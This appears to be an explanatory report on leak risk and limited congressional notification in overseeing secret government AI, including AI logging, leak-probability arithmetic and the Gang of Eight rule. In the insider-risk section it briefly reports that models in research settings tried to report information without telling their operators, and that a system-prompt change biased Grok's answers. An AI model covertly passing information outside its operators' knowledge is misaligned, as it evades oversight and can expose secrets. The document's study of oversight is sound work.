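# Leak risk and limited notification in the oversight of secret government AI

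## What overseers of government AI would need to see

Oversight of secret government AI means that people outside the chain of command check how intelligence agencies, armed forces and police use AI systems whose work the public is not allowed to see. The overseers may be legislators, judges, inspectors or auditors. They need records of what the systems did, but agencies guard those records closely because each extra reader could leak them. One common compromise is limited notification, in which the government tells a few named legislators, usually from both main parties, instead of the full committee that oversees the activity.

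Overseers already have a lot to check. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on its national security AI policy, the Department of Defense (which the administration calls the Department of War) agreed with eight AI companies in May 2026 to put their systems on its classified networks. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that AI now helps to identify and rank targets in live operations. The policy, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), holds commanders and agency heads responsible for lawful use and orders new rules on governance and reporting, but it does not mention Congress.

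The case for an outside check is that AI could replace people who can resist unlawful orders. Soldiers and civil servants can refuse such an order, stall it or report it, and they have their own legal duties and reputations to consider. *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe, 2026) argues that AI systems could eventually do the work of entire bureaucracies and that, unless the law requires otherwise, officials could build them to obey without question. *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, from the research group Forethought, cites South Korea in 2024, where several commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis. AI systems in their place might have complied. Forethought also argues that AI is in principle much easier to audit than a person because it creates records automatically, but this helps only if someone outside can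 read those records.

### How secrecy rules decide who may read

The American classification rules come mainly from President Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). Officials classify information as Confidential if they expect a leak to damage national security, Secret if they expect serious damage, and Top Secret if they expect exceptionally grave damage.

A security clearance makes someone eligible for access to classified information, but the person must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a need to know, meaning that their work requires the information. Roos, in an article for History.com, puts the number of Americans with Top Secret clearances at 1.3 million, yet only a few dozen people may read some Top Secret documents. Agencies use compartments to limit access this narrowly. A compartment is a set of secrets open only to people on its own access list, whatever clearance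 others hold. Sometimes the existence of a record is itself classified, and an agency may then refuse to confirm or deny that it has one.

The order forbids officials from classifying anything to conceal lawbreaking or prevent embarrassment, but somebody has to see the material to notice a breach.

### What an AI log holds

An AI log is a record of what people asked an AI system, what data it used, what it answered and what it did. A chatbot's log may be little more than a list of questions and replies. An agent, an AI system that works through a task in many steps with tools such as databases or email, produces a longer log. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey of logging methods, covers prompts and responses, what an agent sends to each tool, what the tool returns, and messages between agents. Some methods capture every call to a model or tool but not these messages, so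 they don't record when one agent hands a task to another. The guidance in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also covers reasoning traces, including plans that the agent rejected.

The log also has to tie each action to a person. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) traces authority from the human user through the organization that runs the system, a planning agent and its sub-agents, to the database. A record that names only the last agent in the chain does not show who wanted the database searched.

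Overseers would need to see a system's standing instructions as much as the questions analysts ask it. Most systems have a system prompt, which is text that the developer places ahead of every request. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes how a change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok in May 2025 led it to bring up alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. In a government system, an instruction in the system prompt could bias thousands of analyses while each analyst's questions looked innocent.

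Overseers cannot assume that a log exists, since some AI products let users turn logging off. Under the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, an agency's use of an AI platform does not by itself create a federal record, which the agency could destroy only under an approved schedule. A log left in the system is not a record either, but it becomes one if the agency captures it, for example for an investigation. The guidance covers office tasks such as research and drafting, and classified networks have their own monitoring rules, so it is weak evidence of what an intelligence agency keeps. The vendor may well have no copy because, as Forethought notes, government contracts often require the company to retain no data.

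In October 2026, two senior House Democrats, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, were still asking about the White House's rules for keeping its staff's AI prompts and the responses. *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* (Wilkinson, 2026) reported that they had requested a closed-door briefing on these rules and other matters.

### Why a log gives away more than a finding

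One comparison is with a covert action, an operation meant to influence events abroad while hiding the role of the United States. The President authorizes it in a finding, a signed document that gives the grounds. A leaked finding can do great damage, but it exposes one decision and need not identify the informants or phone taps behind it.

The example system is an imagined AI that combines intelligence from several agencies and recommends people for surveillance. O'Keefe describes a similar system that would pool purchased data, camera footage, intelligence and mortgage applications, identify possible crimes and obtain warrants. Suppose an analyst asks the example system who at a certain port might be helping smugglers. The system reads an intercepted call, an informant's report from the harbor office and location data from a broker, and recommends surveillance of a shipping clerk.

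Anyone who read the log entry for that one request would learn who the target and the analyst are, and that the government can listen to that phone network. They would also have a clue to the source, because few people could have supplied the harbor report. The question itself would show them what the government did not know that morning. A busy system would add many entries like this every day.

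Log entries can also be sensitive in combination. Under the 2009 order, officials may classify a collection of unclassified items if together they reveal a connection that the separate items do not. Combining data can also expose people's private lives. Guariglia (2026), in *Statement of Matthew Guariglia, Ph.D*, testimony to a House subcommittee for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, gave the example of an AI that infers someone's tie to a mosque from website visits, social media activity and the location of a phone during services. A leaked log of such inferences would hurt the people in it as well as the agency.

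### The leak surface

The leak surface is all the people, copies and systems through which a secret could get out. It includes the legislators who are told, any aides they may bring, and the officials who brief them. In *Deep Secrecy*, a law review article on the structure of government secrets, Pozen (2010) explains that telling more people raises the risk because more people can give the secret away, on purpose or by accident, and because more talk among insiders leaves more for outsiders to pick up. The risk also depends on who is told. Pozen imagines a CIA assassination plot that only the agency's leadership and a few White House officials know about. If a handful of Justice Department lawyers, whose main job is to enforce the law, are also told, they may object and take their objections to still more officials.

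The remaining leak risk comes from the copies, backups, and networks that hold the record, and from the administrators who keep them running. Administrators can reach the files without being briefed. Pistillo and colleagues' list of insiders includes Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, and Harold Martin, an IT specialist at a defense contractor. They would add the AI model itself. A model on a classified network has the access that makes any insider dangerous, and in research settings models have tried to report information without telling the people who run them. Pistillo and colleagues caution that behavior in a staged test may not carry over to real use.

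Limited notification restricts who is briefed, but not who can read the agency's servers. If an agency cuts a briefing from forty people to eight, its system administrators can still read whatever they could read before. The risk of a leak also depends on the form of disclosure. A spoken briefing informs a few more people and may create no copies. If the agency hands over raw logs, the overseers need secure storage and staff to maintain it, which adds both people and machines that could leak the material.

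### Four disclosure levels

A disclosure level is how much an overseer learns. For the example system, the levels run from knowing only that it exists to seeing the full log. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) proposes a similar arrangement for commercial AI, with separate views of an agent's record for users, developers, auditors and the people its actions affect.

| Disclosure level | What the overseer gets | What the overseer could detect | What stays hidden |
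|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | The system's name and general purpose | That there is something to ask about | How anyone uses it |
| Authorization | The signed approval, with legal grounds and limits | An unlawful purpose or a missing safeguard | Whether operators respect the limits |
| Summary figures | Counts of requests, recommendations and known errors | Sudden growth, high error rates, careless review | Abuse too small to move the totals |
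| Raw logs | Questions, data, reasoning, actions and operator identities | Who the targets were and the reasons on record | Whatever happened off the log |

O'Keefe warns of a government that scrutinizes its political opponents and ignores its allies. Suppose the example system recommends 2,000 people for surveillance in a year, and 12 of them are opposition politicians whom an official wanted watched. An overseer who knows only that the system exists cannot detect this. Reading the authorization hardly helps, since no sensible official would state the motive in it. In the summary figures, the 12 are 0.6 percent of the total, listed under a lawful heading such as foreign contacts. They would stand out only if the overseer had asked in advance for a count of politicians and the agency had reported it honestly.

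With the raw logs, the overseer can search for every legislator's and candidate's name and read the reasons in each case. Spot checks are much weaker. A random sample of 100 of the 2,000 recommendations has about a 46 percent chance (1 − 0.95¹²) of including any of the twelve, and a single odd case is easy to explain away.

Summary figures are better for detecting failures that run through the whole system. Guariglia worries about officials who rubber-stamp what an AI recommends. If reviewers approve 99 percent of recommendations and typically spend twenty seconds on each, overseers can detect the problem from those two numbers without learning who the targets are.

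Raw logs can also miss favoritism, which consists partly in leaving some people alone. There may be no entry for an ally whom no analyst ever asked about. An overseer might have to run matched cases through the system, identical except for party, to see whether it treats them alike. Ezell and colleagues, writing about AI incidents in general, include system documentation and access to the system, along with activity logs, among the things an investigator may need.

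### The four choices in every design

Anyone designing oversight of a secret government AI system has to decide who is told, how much they learn, when they learn it, and what they may then do. Pozen measures the depth of a secret in nearly the same terms, by how many people know, what sorts of people they are, how much they know, and when they learn it. A secret is deep if outsiders don't know it exists, and shallow if they know it exists but not what it contains. Telling an overseer only that a system exists therefore makes the secret shallower and lets the overseer start asking about the system.

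Under the Gang of Eight rule in American law, the President can limit notice of a covert action to eight congressional leaders, although *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) points out that some military operations fall outside that law. Eight busy politicians without technical staff could learn little from several million log entries, and every expert they bring in to help adds to the risk of a leak.

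The level of disclosure also affects when overseers can review a system. An agency can show them the authorization before the example system first runs, but logs of real use exist only after the surveillance has begun. O'Keefe thinks AI acts too fast and on too large a scale for later review to be enough, and wants Congress to approve the riskiest uses beforehand. Overseers who review a system late may also find fewer records, because National Archives guidance lets agencies destroy some short-lived AI records as soon as they no longer need them.

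Pozen's four measures describe what people know but not what they can do about it. A legislator who finds the twelve politicians in the log but may not take notes, consult a lawyer or tell a colleague can do little beyond complaining to the officials who gave the briefing. Using a stronger power, such as a vote to cut off the system's funding, reduces secrecy because the legislator has to tell the other members something about what they are voting on.

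## How leak risk grows with the number of people told

Telling fewer people makes a leak less likely, but each legislator left out of a briefing is one fewer person checking the agency. It therefore matters how much the risk falls, which a short formula can calculate given an estimate of how often people leak.

### The chance of at least one leak

Let p be the chance that one person who knows a secret leaks it within a year, by accident or on purpose. Suppose that p is the same for everyone and that nobody's behavior affects anyone else's. One person then keeps the secret for a year with probability 1 − p. The secret survives the year only if all N people keep it, and since independent probabilities multiply, the chance of that is (1 − p)^N. Over t years it is (1 − p)^(Nt). The chance of at least one leak is therefore:

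1 − (1 − p)^(Nt)

Ten people who know a secret for four years carry the same risk of a leak as forty people who know it for one year. While the risk is small, it is roughly N × p × t, where N is the number of people, p is each person's chance of leaking in a year, and t is the number of years. Doubling the group therefore roughly doubles the risk. At higher levels, the risk grows more slowly, because many of the extra leaks would reveal a secret that had already leaked.

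### Estimating how often people leak

Finding a value for p is hard. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) estimates it from three exposed secrets, to test whether huge numbers of people could have kept quiet about, say, a faked moon landing. The first was PRISM, a National Security Agency (NSA) program for spying on internet users, which Edward Snowden exposed in 2013. The second was the Tuskegee experiment, in which the US Public Health Service watched Black men in Alabama suffer from syphilis without treating them, until Peter Buxtun exposed it in 1972. The third was the FBI forensics scandal, in which unsound laboratory work helped to convict innocent people. Frederic Whitehurst, who worked in the laboratory, made it public.

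| Secret | Most people who could have known | Years to exposure | Estimated p per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 in a million |
| Tuskegee | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 in a million |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 2.45 in 10,000 |

Grimes assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50 percent by the time each secret came out, and solved for p, the chance that any one person leaks the secret in a given year. He deliberately used high head counts. For PRISM, he counted the NSA's entire staff, which lowers his estimate of p and makes it a best case for the conspirators.

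His formula differs slightly from the one above. He treats leaks as random events whose yearly rate is the chance that at least one of the N people talks, so the chance of a leak within t years is 1 − exp(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N)). For small groups, the two formulas agree almost exactly. For 2,000 people at the highest p, his gives a 32 percent chance of a leak within a year, and the simpler one above gives 39 percent. His rate cannot exceed one leak a year, so an unlimited number of people would have a 37 percent chance of keeping a secret for a year. That is hard to believe, and the simpler formula doesn't cap the rate.

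Grimes's *Correction* (2016), published five weeks later, fixed the equations for groups that change in size. In the original, the chance that a secret had come out could fall as the people who knew it died, which is impossible for a cumulative risk. Grimes had estimated that the risk for a one-off event passes 5 percent when the group has about 650 people. The corrected figure is about 1,328 people over ten years. His results for groups of constant size did not change.

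The philosopher Kurtis Hagen raises more basic objections in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022). He points out that the size of an institution is a poor guide to how many people in it know a given secret. If only 300 of the NSA's 30,000 staff had known about PRISM, the estimate of p would be a hundred times higher. Hagen also disputes the start date Grimes used for Tuskegee. Grimes counted from 1947, when penicillin was available and doctors withheld it, but they had been deceiving the men since 1932. Counting all 40 years lowers p to about 2.6 in a million.

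The three cases also have little in common. The Tuskegee researchers published their results in medical journals, so in a sense they hid the experiment mainly from its subjects. Hagen cites another philosopher, M Dentith, who objects that none of the three whistleblowers was part of the conspiracy he exposed. Hagen thinks this goes too far, since all three at least worked inside the institutions involved.

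The most serious problem is that Grimes estimated p from three secrets that were all exposed, because nobody can count the ones that held. This selection pushes p up, while the generous head counts push it down, and nobody knows which effect is larger. All three secrets also involved conduct that somebody inside found wrong, so the estimate may not apply to a lawful and well-run program, which might give no one a reason to talk.

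Hagen also argues that a leak does not always expose a secret. Mark Klein, an AT&T technician, said in 2006 that his company was helping the NSA collect data, and two NSA employees, Bill Binney and Thomas Drake, also raised the alarm. Little changed until Snowden produced documents. An agency could deny a legislator's account of a spoken briefing, but it would struggle to deny a copy of an AI system's raw log.

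### Adding overseers to a secret that officials already know

These estimates are too weak to predict anything, but they can illustrate how risk grows with the number of people told. At the highest estimate, 2.45 in 10,000 per person per year, the chance of a leak within a year is about 0.2 percent if eight people know a secret, about 1 percent if 40 people know, and about 12 percent if all 535 members of Congress know.

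However, the overseers of a government program are never the only people who know about it. Suppose that 2,000 officials know about the example system, counting the analysts who use it, the engineers who maintain it and the managers above them. With no overseers, the chance of a leak within a year is 38.7 percent. Telling eight legislators raises it to 38.9 percent, and telling 40 raises it to 39.3 percent. Telling eight legislators instead of 40 therefore lowers the risk by less than half a percentage point.

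The result changes if legislators are much more likely to leak than officials. If each overseer has a 1 percent chance of leaking in a year, about 41 times the officials' rate, the total chance of a leak that year is about 43 percent with eight overseers and 59 percent with 40.

| Who knows, and how often they leak | No overseers | 8 overseers | 40 overseers | 535 overseers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
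| Overseers only, p = 2.45 in 10,000 | 0% | 0.2% | 1.0% | 12.3% |
| 2,000 officials and overseers, all at 2.45 in 10,000 | 38.7% | 38.9% | 39.3% | 46.3% |
| 2,000 officials at 2.45 in 10,000, overseers at 1% | 38.7% | 43% | 59% | over 99% |
| 2,000 officials at 4.09 in a million, overseers at 1% | 0.8% | 8% | 34% | over 99% |

So the case for a small group depends on whether legislators leak far more often than officials do. For 40 overseers to add as much risk as the 2,000 officials, each would have to be about 50 times as likely to leak as an official. The officials' own rate matters too. If they are as discreet as Grimes's PRISM estimate implies and the overseers are leak-prone, as in the bottom row of the table, almost all the risk comes from the overseers, and limiting their number reduces it a lot.

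The number of officials who already know the secret also matters. If only 50 know it and everyone leaks at the same rate, telling 40 legislators raises the risk of a leak from 1.2 to 2.2 percent. Limited notification makes most sense for an operation that this few executive branch officials know about. It helps much less with a system that has thousands of users. The NSA's warrantless surveillance became public in 2005 even though the White House had briefed only a few legislators.

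None of these percentages measures how much harm a leak would do. An engineer who can copy the example system's logs can reveal far more than a legislator who knows only that the system exists.

### Where independence fails

The formula treats each person's decision to leak as independent of everyone else's. Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, states a related assumption, that the process is memoryless, so someone who has kept quiet for ten years is exactly as likely to talk next week as someone who heard the secret yesterday. Real people don't behave like this, and some of the differences change the case for telling only a small group.

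People who know the same secret often share a reason to leak it. Suppose that 40 overseers each have a 1 percent chance of leaking in a year. If they act independently, the chance of at least one leak is 33 percent, and cutting the group to eight lowers it to 8 percent. Now suppose that they leak only when the agency does something outrageous, which happens one year in ten, and that each then has a 10 percent chance of leaking. Each person's average risk is still 1 percent a year, but the leaks are concentrated in the bad years. In a year picked at random, the chance of at least one leak is about 10 percent with 40 overseers and 6 percent with eight, so cutting the group reduces the risk much less than it would if they acted independently. In a bad year, the chance is about 99 percent with 40 and 57 percent with eight. On these assumptions, keeping the group small does the most to prevent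 leaks in the years when the public has the most reason to want them.

The secret also spreads, for instance when a legislator asks an aide about a briefing, so the number of people who know it can grow without anyone deciding to tell more people.

The size of the group also affects p, because people are more careful when they expect to get caught. A former senior FBI official told The Intercept (*Trump Administration Referred a Record Number of Leaks for Criminal Investigation*, 2021) that investigators often cannot narrow down the suspects because too many people had access. If only eight legislators knew a secret, all of them would be obvious suspects. If they were among 2,008 people who knew, each could hide about as easily as an analyst could, so keeping the briefing small adds little deterrence when the secret has already spread widely inside the government.

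Finally, the arithmetic applies only if any one person can give the whole secret away. Anyone who has been briefed can do so, but a single overseer of an encrypted log cannot if designers split the key among several overseers.

### Who leaks, on the record

Official statistics are a poor guide to whether legislators leak more than officials do. When an agency thinks someone has leaked its classified information, it can send the Justice Department a referral, a report of a possible crime. According to the Federation of American Scientists, a research group that follows government secrecy, agencies sent between 18 and 55 referrals a year from 2009 to 2015. Federation of American Scientists (2019) put the average for the Obama years at 39. The number jumped to 120 in 2017, then fell to 88 in 2018 and 71 in 2019. The Intercept obtained the latest count, which adds 55 for the first nine months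 of 2020 and brings the total since 2017 to at least 334.

The jump does not prove that leaking tripled. The CIA sent 75 of the 2017 referrals, and The Intercept's *CIA Drove Spike in Media Leak Investigation Requests Under Trump* (2021) showed that many of them concerned older leaks. Over the previous decade, the agency had made 93 percent of its referrals in the same year that it opened a file on the leak, compared with 41 percent in 2017. David Laufman, who supervised leak investigations at the Justice Department at the time, recalled that more of the referrals were too weak to justify an investigation.

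The 39 referrals a year amount to about three for every 100,000 of the 1.3 million Americans with Top Secret clearances, and they cover every secret those people know. Agencies surely miss or ignore many leaks. Even so, this rough calculation suggests that a yearly p of 2.45 in 10,000 is too high for one ordinary secret, though it may be too low for a scandalous one.

Investigators rarely identify the leaker. The Federation of American Scientists' *FBI Found 14 Intel Leak Suspects in Past 5 Years* gives the most recent published count of suspects, for 2005 to 2009. Agencies made 183 referrals, the FBI opened 26 investigations and identified 14 suspects, and prosecutors had charged none of them at the time of the count. The FBI said the item most often missing from referrals was a complete list of the people with authorized access. None of these counts separates leakers in Congress from leakers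 in the executive branch.

Counting news stories does not help either. In July 2017, Republicans on the Senate homeland security committee published a list of at least 125 articles that they said contained harmful leaks. The Committee to Protect Journalists' *US Senate report on leaks and national security is deeply flawed* (2017) criticized the senators, who had also published the reporters' names. Whatever its merits, the list shows how much was leaked but does not identify the leakers.

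The best evidence on Congress comes from the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Department of Justice's Issuance of Compulsory Process* (2024), an internal watchdog's account of four leak investigations that began in 2017. For one story in *The Washington Post*, about 155 people had or may have had access to the leaked information, including at least six members of Congress and 22 staffers (about 18 percent of the total). For another *Post* story, the number was "substantially more than 200 individuals." In the investigation of a leak to *The New York Times*, an agent said that nobody from Congress was among the people with possible access.

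The investigators turned toward Congress because of the timing. In the case with 155 possible sources, a reporter asked the FBI for comment on related material only hours after the members and staffers had reviewed the documents. Officials had known the information for much longer. This is evidence that the risk rises just after a briefing, but an official who wanted to leak also had good reason to wait until then, because the briefing had just added 28 suspects.

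In the two *Post* investigations, prosecutors sought the phone and email records of two members of Congress and 43 staffers. They used search warrants to investigate one former staffer, then concluded that this person probably was not the source. They charged nobody with leaking in any of the four investigations. In a separate case, James Wolfe, the security director of the Senate Intelligence Committee, pleaded guilty to lying to the FBI about his contacts with reporters, but prosecutors never charged him with disclosing classified information.

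A former CIA official told The Intercept that colleagues broadly agreed that the leaks came largely from the House Intelligence Committee. That may be right, but the official was anonymous and offered no proof, and the CIA had an obvious interest in blaming someone else. Congress can lose access to information on suspicion alone, as it did after the 2025 leak of an assessment of strikes on Iran.

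A leak investigation can also expose the overseers. The Inspector General found that prosecutors had sought most of the staffers' records simply because the staffers had seen the material shortly before publication. A list of calls, even without their content, can reveal which whistleblowers a legislator has talked to, and the Inspector General warned that seeking such records could discourage Congress from doing its job. A legislator who accepts a secret briefing therefore takes a personal risk, whether or not anyone in Congress leaks.

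The search for leakers has since intensified. By July 2026 the Pentagon and the Justice Department had formed a joint task force to find and prosecute them, according to WMAL's *Hegseth* (2026). In CBS News' *Rep. Jason Crow says Congress hasn't been briefed on Hegseth leak investigation*, Crow, a Democrat, said that he and his colleagues had received no information about the defense secretary's inquiry. Law360's *DOJ Tries For Third Case Against Comey, Alleging Doc Leak* reported a criminal complaint that alleges James Comey disclosed sensitive defense information in 2016, when he was director of the FBI, a post at the top of the executive branch.

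The public record thus does not show that legislators are 50 times as leaky as officials, though investigators solve too few cases to rule it out. An administration that wants to use the leak risk to justify limiting notification to a group of eight would need better evidence than it has published.

### Why the executive tolerates its own leaks

The government partly chooses how often officials leak. Pozen (2013), in *The Leaky Leviathan*, counted roughly a dozen prosecutions for leaks to the media in the 96 years after the Espionage Act of 1917, the main law against disclosing defense secrets. He argues that the executive could stop many more leaks if it wanted to, though he accepts that the obstacles usually used to explain the low number are real. Leakers are hard to catch, and a trial would reveal still more secrets.

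In Pozen's account, the government holds back from punishing leakers because leaks are useful to it. Senior officials often plant information with reporters anonymously, which works only if readers can't tell a planted story from a real leak. If the government reliably punished every unauthorized disclosure, people would assume that any anonymous story whose source went unpunished was official. Pozen uses the term "pleaks" for the many disclosures that fall between planted stories and real leaks. Leaks also help information move between agencies, and they placate members of Congress and journalists who might otherwise demand more openness. Officials limit leaking mostly through informal pressure on one another.

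Pozen based this on interviews with officials and journalists and on government records, and events since 2013 have tested it. Prosecutions have become more common. The Intercept cites a count of eight people prosecuted for leaks to the press in President Trump's first term, about the same as under Obama. That number is high by historical standards but very small compared with 334 referrals. The Federation of American Scientists' *37 Leak Cases Were Reported to Dept of Justice in 2016* (2017) noted that Obama's prosecutions and new security rules had barely changed the yearly number of referrals. The group concluded that some leaking will persist whatever the government does, and that agencies should classify less and give fewer people security clearances.

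If Pozen is right, administrations have a reason to complain more about leaks from Congress than about leaks from their own officials. A leak from a legislator can do the same damage as one from an official, but the White House has less control over its timing and benefits less from it. Complaints about leaks from Congress are therefore weak evidence of how often legislators leak.

### What one person with network access can do

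The largest modern breaches came from military personnel and a contractor, not from oversight briefings. Chelsea Manning, an Army private, copied State Department cables and other records from a classified network that soldiers and diplomats shared, and gave them to WikiLeaks in 2010. Snowden was one contractor at an agency with about 30,000 staff. Jack Teixeira, an Air National Guardsman in Massachusetts who helped maintain computer networks, posted intelligence documents in an online chat group, and they spread more widely in 2023.

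The Intercept compares the Manning and Snowden cases with a *USA Today* story about a secret surveillance program at the Drug Enforcement Administration. Reporters interviewed more than a dozen current and former officials to describe that one program, while Manning and Snowden each handed over vast numbers of records alone. The NSA made two referrals on the day the first Snowden story appeared, which shows that yearly totals of referrals are a poor measure of damage.

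After the Manning and Snowden leaks, agencies expanded the systems that record which files employees open or print. Paul Rosenzweig, a former federal prosecutor, told The Intercept that such records have made leakers much easier to trace. Agencies could monitor overseers the same way if the overseers read AI logs on government machines. That would probably make overseers less likely to leak, but it would also let agencies see which entries the overseers had opened.

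## The Gang of Eight rule for covert action

Since 1980, American law has let the President tell only eight members of Congress, rather than the full intelligence committees, about an especially sensitive covert action. These members, called the Gang of Eight, are the party leaders of both houses and the senior member of each party on both intelligence committees, so there are always four from each party. The rule is part of a procedure in section 3093 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code that begins with the President's decision to act.

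### From the finding to the full committees

The U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* requires the President to first determine, in a written finding, that a covert action is necessary to support identifiable foreign policy objectives and important to national security. In an emergency the President can decide before the finding is written, but officials must note the decision at the time and turn it into a written finding within 48 hours. A finding cannot approve an action that has already happened or authorize a breach of the Constitution or any statute. It must name every agency that will fund the action or play a significant part in it, and state whether outsiders, such as a foreign government, will be involved. Agencies may not spend money on the action until the finding exists.

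The President must then report the finding in writing to both intelligence committees, as soon as possible and before the action begins. From then on, agencies must keep the committees "fully and currently informed," including about significant failures, and hand over any material on the action that either committee requests, including its legal basis. These duties apply only so far as they are consistent with protecting sensitive sources and methods and "other exceptionally sensitive matters," which gives agencies some room to hold back details. However, under *50 U.S.C. § 3091*, agencies may not refuse on the grounds that telling the committees would itself be an unauthorized disclosure.

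The President must also give written notice of any significant change to an approved action and of any "significant undertaking" within it. To decide what is significant, the President must consider six factors, including the risk to life, the cost, the need for wider authority and the diplomatic damage that a leak would do. The Congressional Research Service (2019) noted that the reporting rules extend to cyber capabilities used in a covert action. The rules should apply to AI in the same way. If the CIA added a target-selecting AI system to an operation already under way, the President would have to consider whether the change required fresh notice.

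These rules apply only to covert action, which the law defines narrowly. The definition excludes activities whose main purpose is to acquire intelligence, as well as traditional diplomatic, military and law enforcement activities. The example system, which combines intelligence and recommends people for surveillance, would probably fall outside the definition. In that case, the President would not need a finding to run it, and the Gang of Eight rule would not apply.

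### Limited notice and the 180-day clock

The President may limit notice of a finding to the eight only after determining that this is essential to meet "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests of the United States." The law does not define those words or assign anyone to review the President's judgment. The President may add other congressional leaders to the eight.

The eight receive the finding, which authorizes the action, and a written statement of the reasons for limiting access. The two committee chairs also get signed copies of the finding. The other committee members are informed that a finding has gone to the eight and get a "general description" of it, so they learn little more than that something exists. Nobody automatically receives figures or logs. The committees can still request documents, but members who have only a general description may not know what to ask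 for.

Suppose that on March 1 the President gives the eight the reasons for limiting access to a finding. By August 28, 180 days later, the President must either open the finding to every member of both committees or explain why the limit is still essential. The new explanation goes to the eight, the only recipients named in the text of the law, although a 2013 Congressional Research Service summary lists all committee members as recipients. The explanation starts another 180 days, and the law does not limit the number of renewals. With eight renewals, a President could keep the full committees out for an entire four-year term.

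### Why Congress settled on eight

In 1980, President Carter sent a force to rescue the American embassy staff held hostage in Iran. The force called off the mission after three helicopters broke down, and another helicopter then hit a refueling plane, killing several rescuers. Carter had not told the intelligence committees beforehand because he feared a leak. The law at the time, the Hughes-Ryan Amendment of 1974, called for notice to up to eight committees "in a timely fashion," which most people took to allow notice after the event.

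Senate Intelligence Committee chairman Birch Bayh was reportedly furious. The Congressional Research Service's *"Gang of Four" Congressional Intelligence Notifications* quotes him as saying "It would have been so easy to tell us," and as saying that anyone who leaked would have been "hung up by his thumbs." Many of his colleagues sided with Carter. A senior Republican on the committee said "To hell with the Congress" and argued that telling more people put more lives in danger.

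Bayh answered that telling a few legislators was better than telling none. He suggested that a President worried about leaks could brief a small subcommittee of five or seven members. "If oversight is to function better, you first need it to function," he said. Later that year Congress wrote a version of this into law, with the number set at eight.

The Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* reports that Congress expected notifications limited to the eight to be rare. The Senate's report on the bill described the eight as advisers who would "share the President's burden on difficult decisions." Senator Walter Huddleston, who managed the bill in the Senate, said that the eight would decide when the full committees should learn of an action, under procedures that the committees would write. The committees' rules do not appear to contain any. Members who took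 part said that any practices that did develop came at the executive branch's insistence.

### The narrower standard after Iran-Contra

Six years later, the Reagan administration was secretly selling arms to Iran, partly to free American hostages in Lebanon, and using the profits to fund rebels in Nicaragua. According to the Congressional Research Service (2006), Reagan signed a finding in January 1986 that authorized a secret transfer of missiles to Iran. Several months later, when the Senate committee still did not know about the missiles, CIA Director William Casey reportedly agreed with its leaders to give prior notice whenever an existing operation was about to supply significant military equipment for the first time.

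When Congress rewrote the law in 1991, House and Senate negotiators wrote in an explanatory statement that the President should limit notice to the Gang of Eight only for an action "of such extraordinary sensitivity or risk to life" that as few people as possible should know about it. They also expected the executive branch to limit knowledge of such an action internally in the same way.

The second expectation is sensible, because limiting a briefing protects a secret most when few officials already know it. A President who met the 1991 standard would therefore have a fairly good case for limited notice. But Congress left the standard out of the statute, which still requires only "extraordinary circumstances."

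### What the eight can do about a covert action

The eight can object, and some observers think that an administration would hesitate to proceed over the objections of congressional leaders from both parties. Peter Hoekstra, a Republican who had led the House Intelligence Committee, rejected other members' claims that they had been powerless. "This is nuts," he told *The Hill* in 2009, adding that he had complained to President George W. Bush at least once and got a policy changed.

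The eight members can also influence funding, though usually after the action has begun. The CIA generally pays for a new covert action from its contingency reserve, which it can spend without further approval from Congress, but it must ask Congress to refill the reserve, normally every year. The eight could press the two committees to refuse, but they would first have to tell the committees about the action. They therefore have some control over an operation that lasts for years, but almost none over one that is finished in a week.

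The sponsors' statements in 1980 suggest that the eight can decide to tell their colleagues. The Congressional Research Service found no statute that clearly stops the committee leaders from sharing what they learn with other committee members. In 2013, it still listed it as an open question whether the eight had ever chosen to inform the committees.

The notified members of Congress cannot veto a covert action. Senator Howard Baker successfully pushed for a provision in the 1980 law establishing that the President does not need the committees' approval to begin an intelligence activity. That provision survives in the U.S. Code's *General congressional oversight provisions*.

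### When even the eight get no notice

Bayh wanted somebody in Congress always to know, but the law still provides for cases where the President tells nobody there beforehand. The President must then "fully inform" the intelligence committees "in a timely fashion" and explain why there was no prior notice. This notice must go to the full committees. The Congressional Research Service reads the law to mean that a President who did not tell the Gang of Eight beforehand cannot tell only them afterward. Congress seems to have intended a short period of extra secrecy at the start of an operation.

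How long a President may delay notice then depends on the meaning of "timely." During the work on the 1991 law, the executive branch argued that the Constitution let the President withhold notice for as long as he considered necessary. The negotiators replied that "timely" meant within a few days, but conceded that they could not stop a President from claiming a constitutional power to wait longer. President George H. W. Bush wrote to the chairman of the House committee that he expected to give notice within a few days and would rely on his constitutional authority for any longer delay. Robert Gates, his nominee to run the CIA, said he would consider resigning if the President withheld notice for more than a few days.

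The two sides agreed on the normal practice but did not settle whose view would prevail if a President refused to give notice. One President's promise does not bind the next, and withheld notice was in dispute again in 2026.

### The Gang of Four

The Gang of Four, also called the Four Corners, consists of the four intelligence committee leaders but not the party leaders. The practice of briefing only a few members is older than both the Gang of Eight and the intelligence committees. Before the mid-1970s, agencies gave spoken, often cursory briefings to a few senior members of other committees. After the 1980 law gave covert action its own procedure, agencies used the Gang of Four mainly for other sensitive activities, especially intelligence collection programs.

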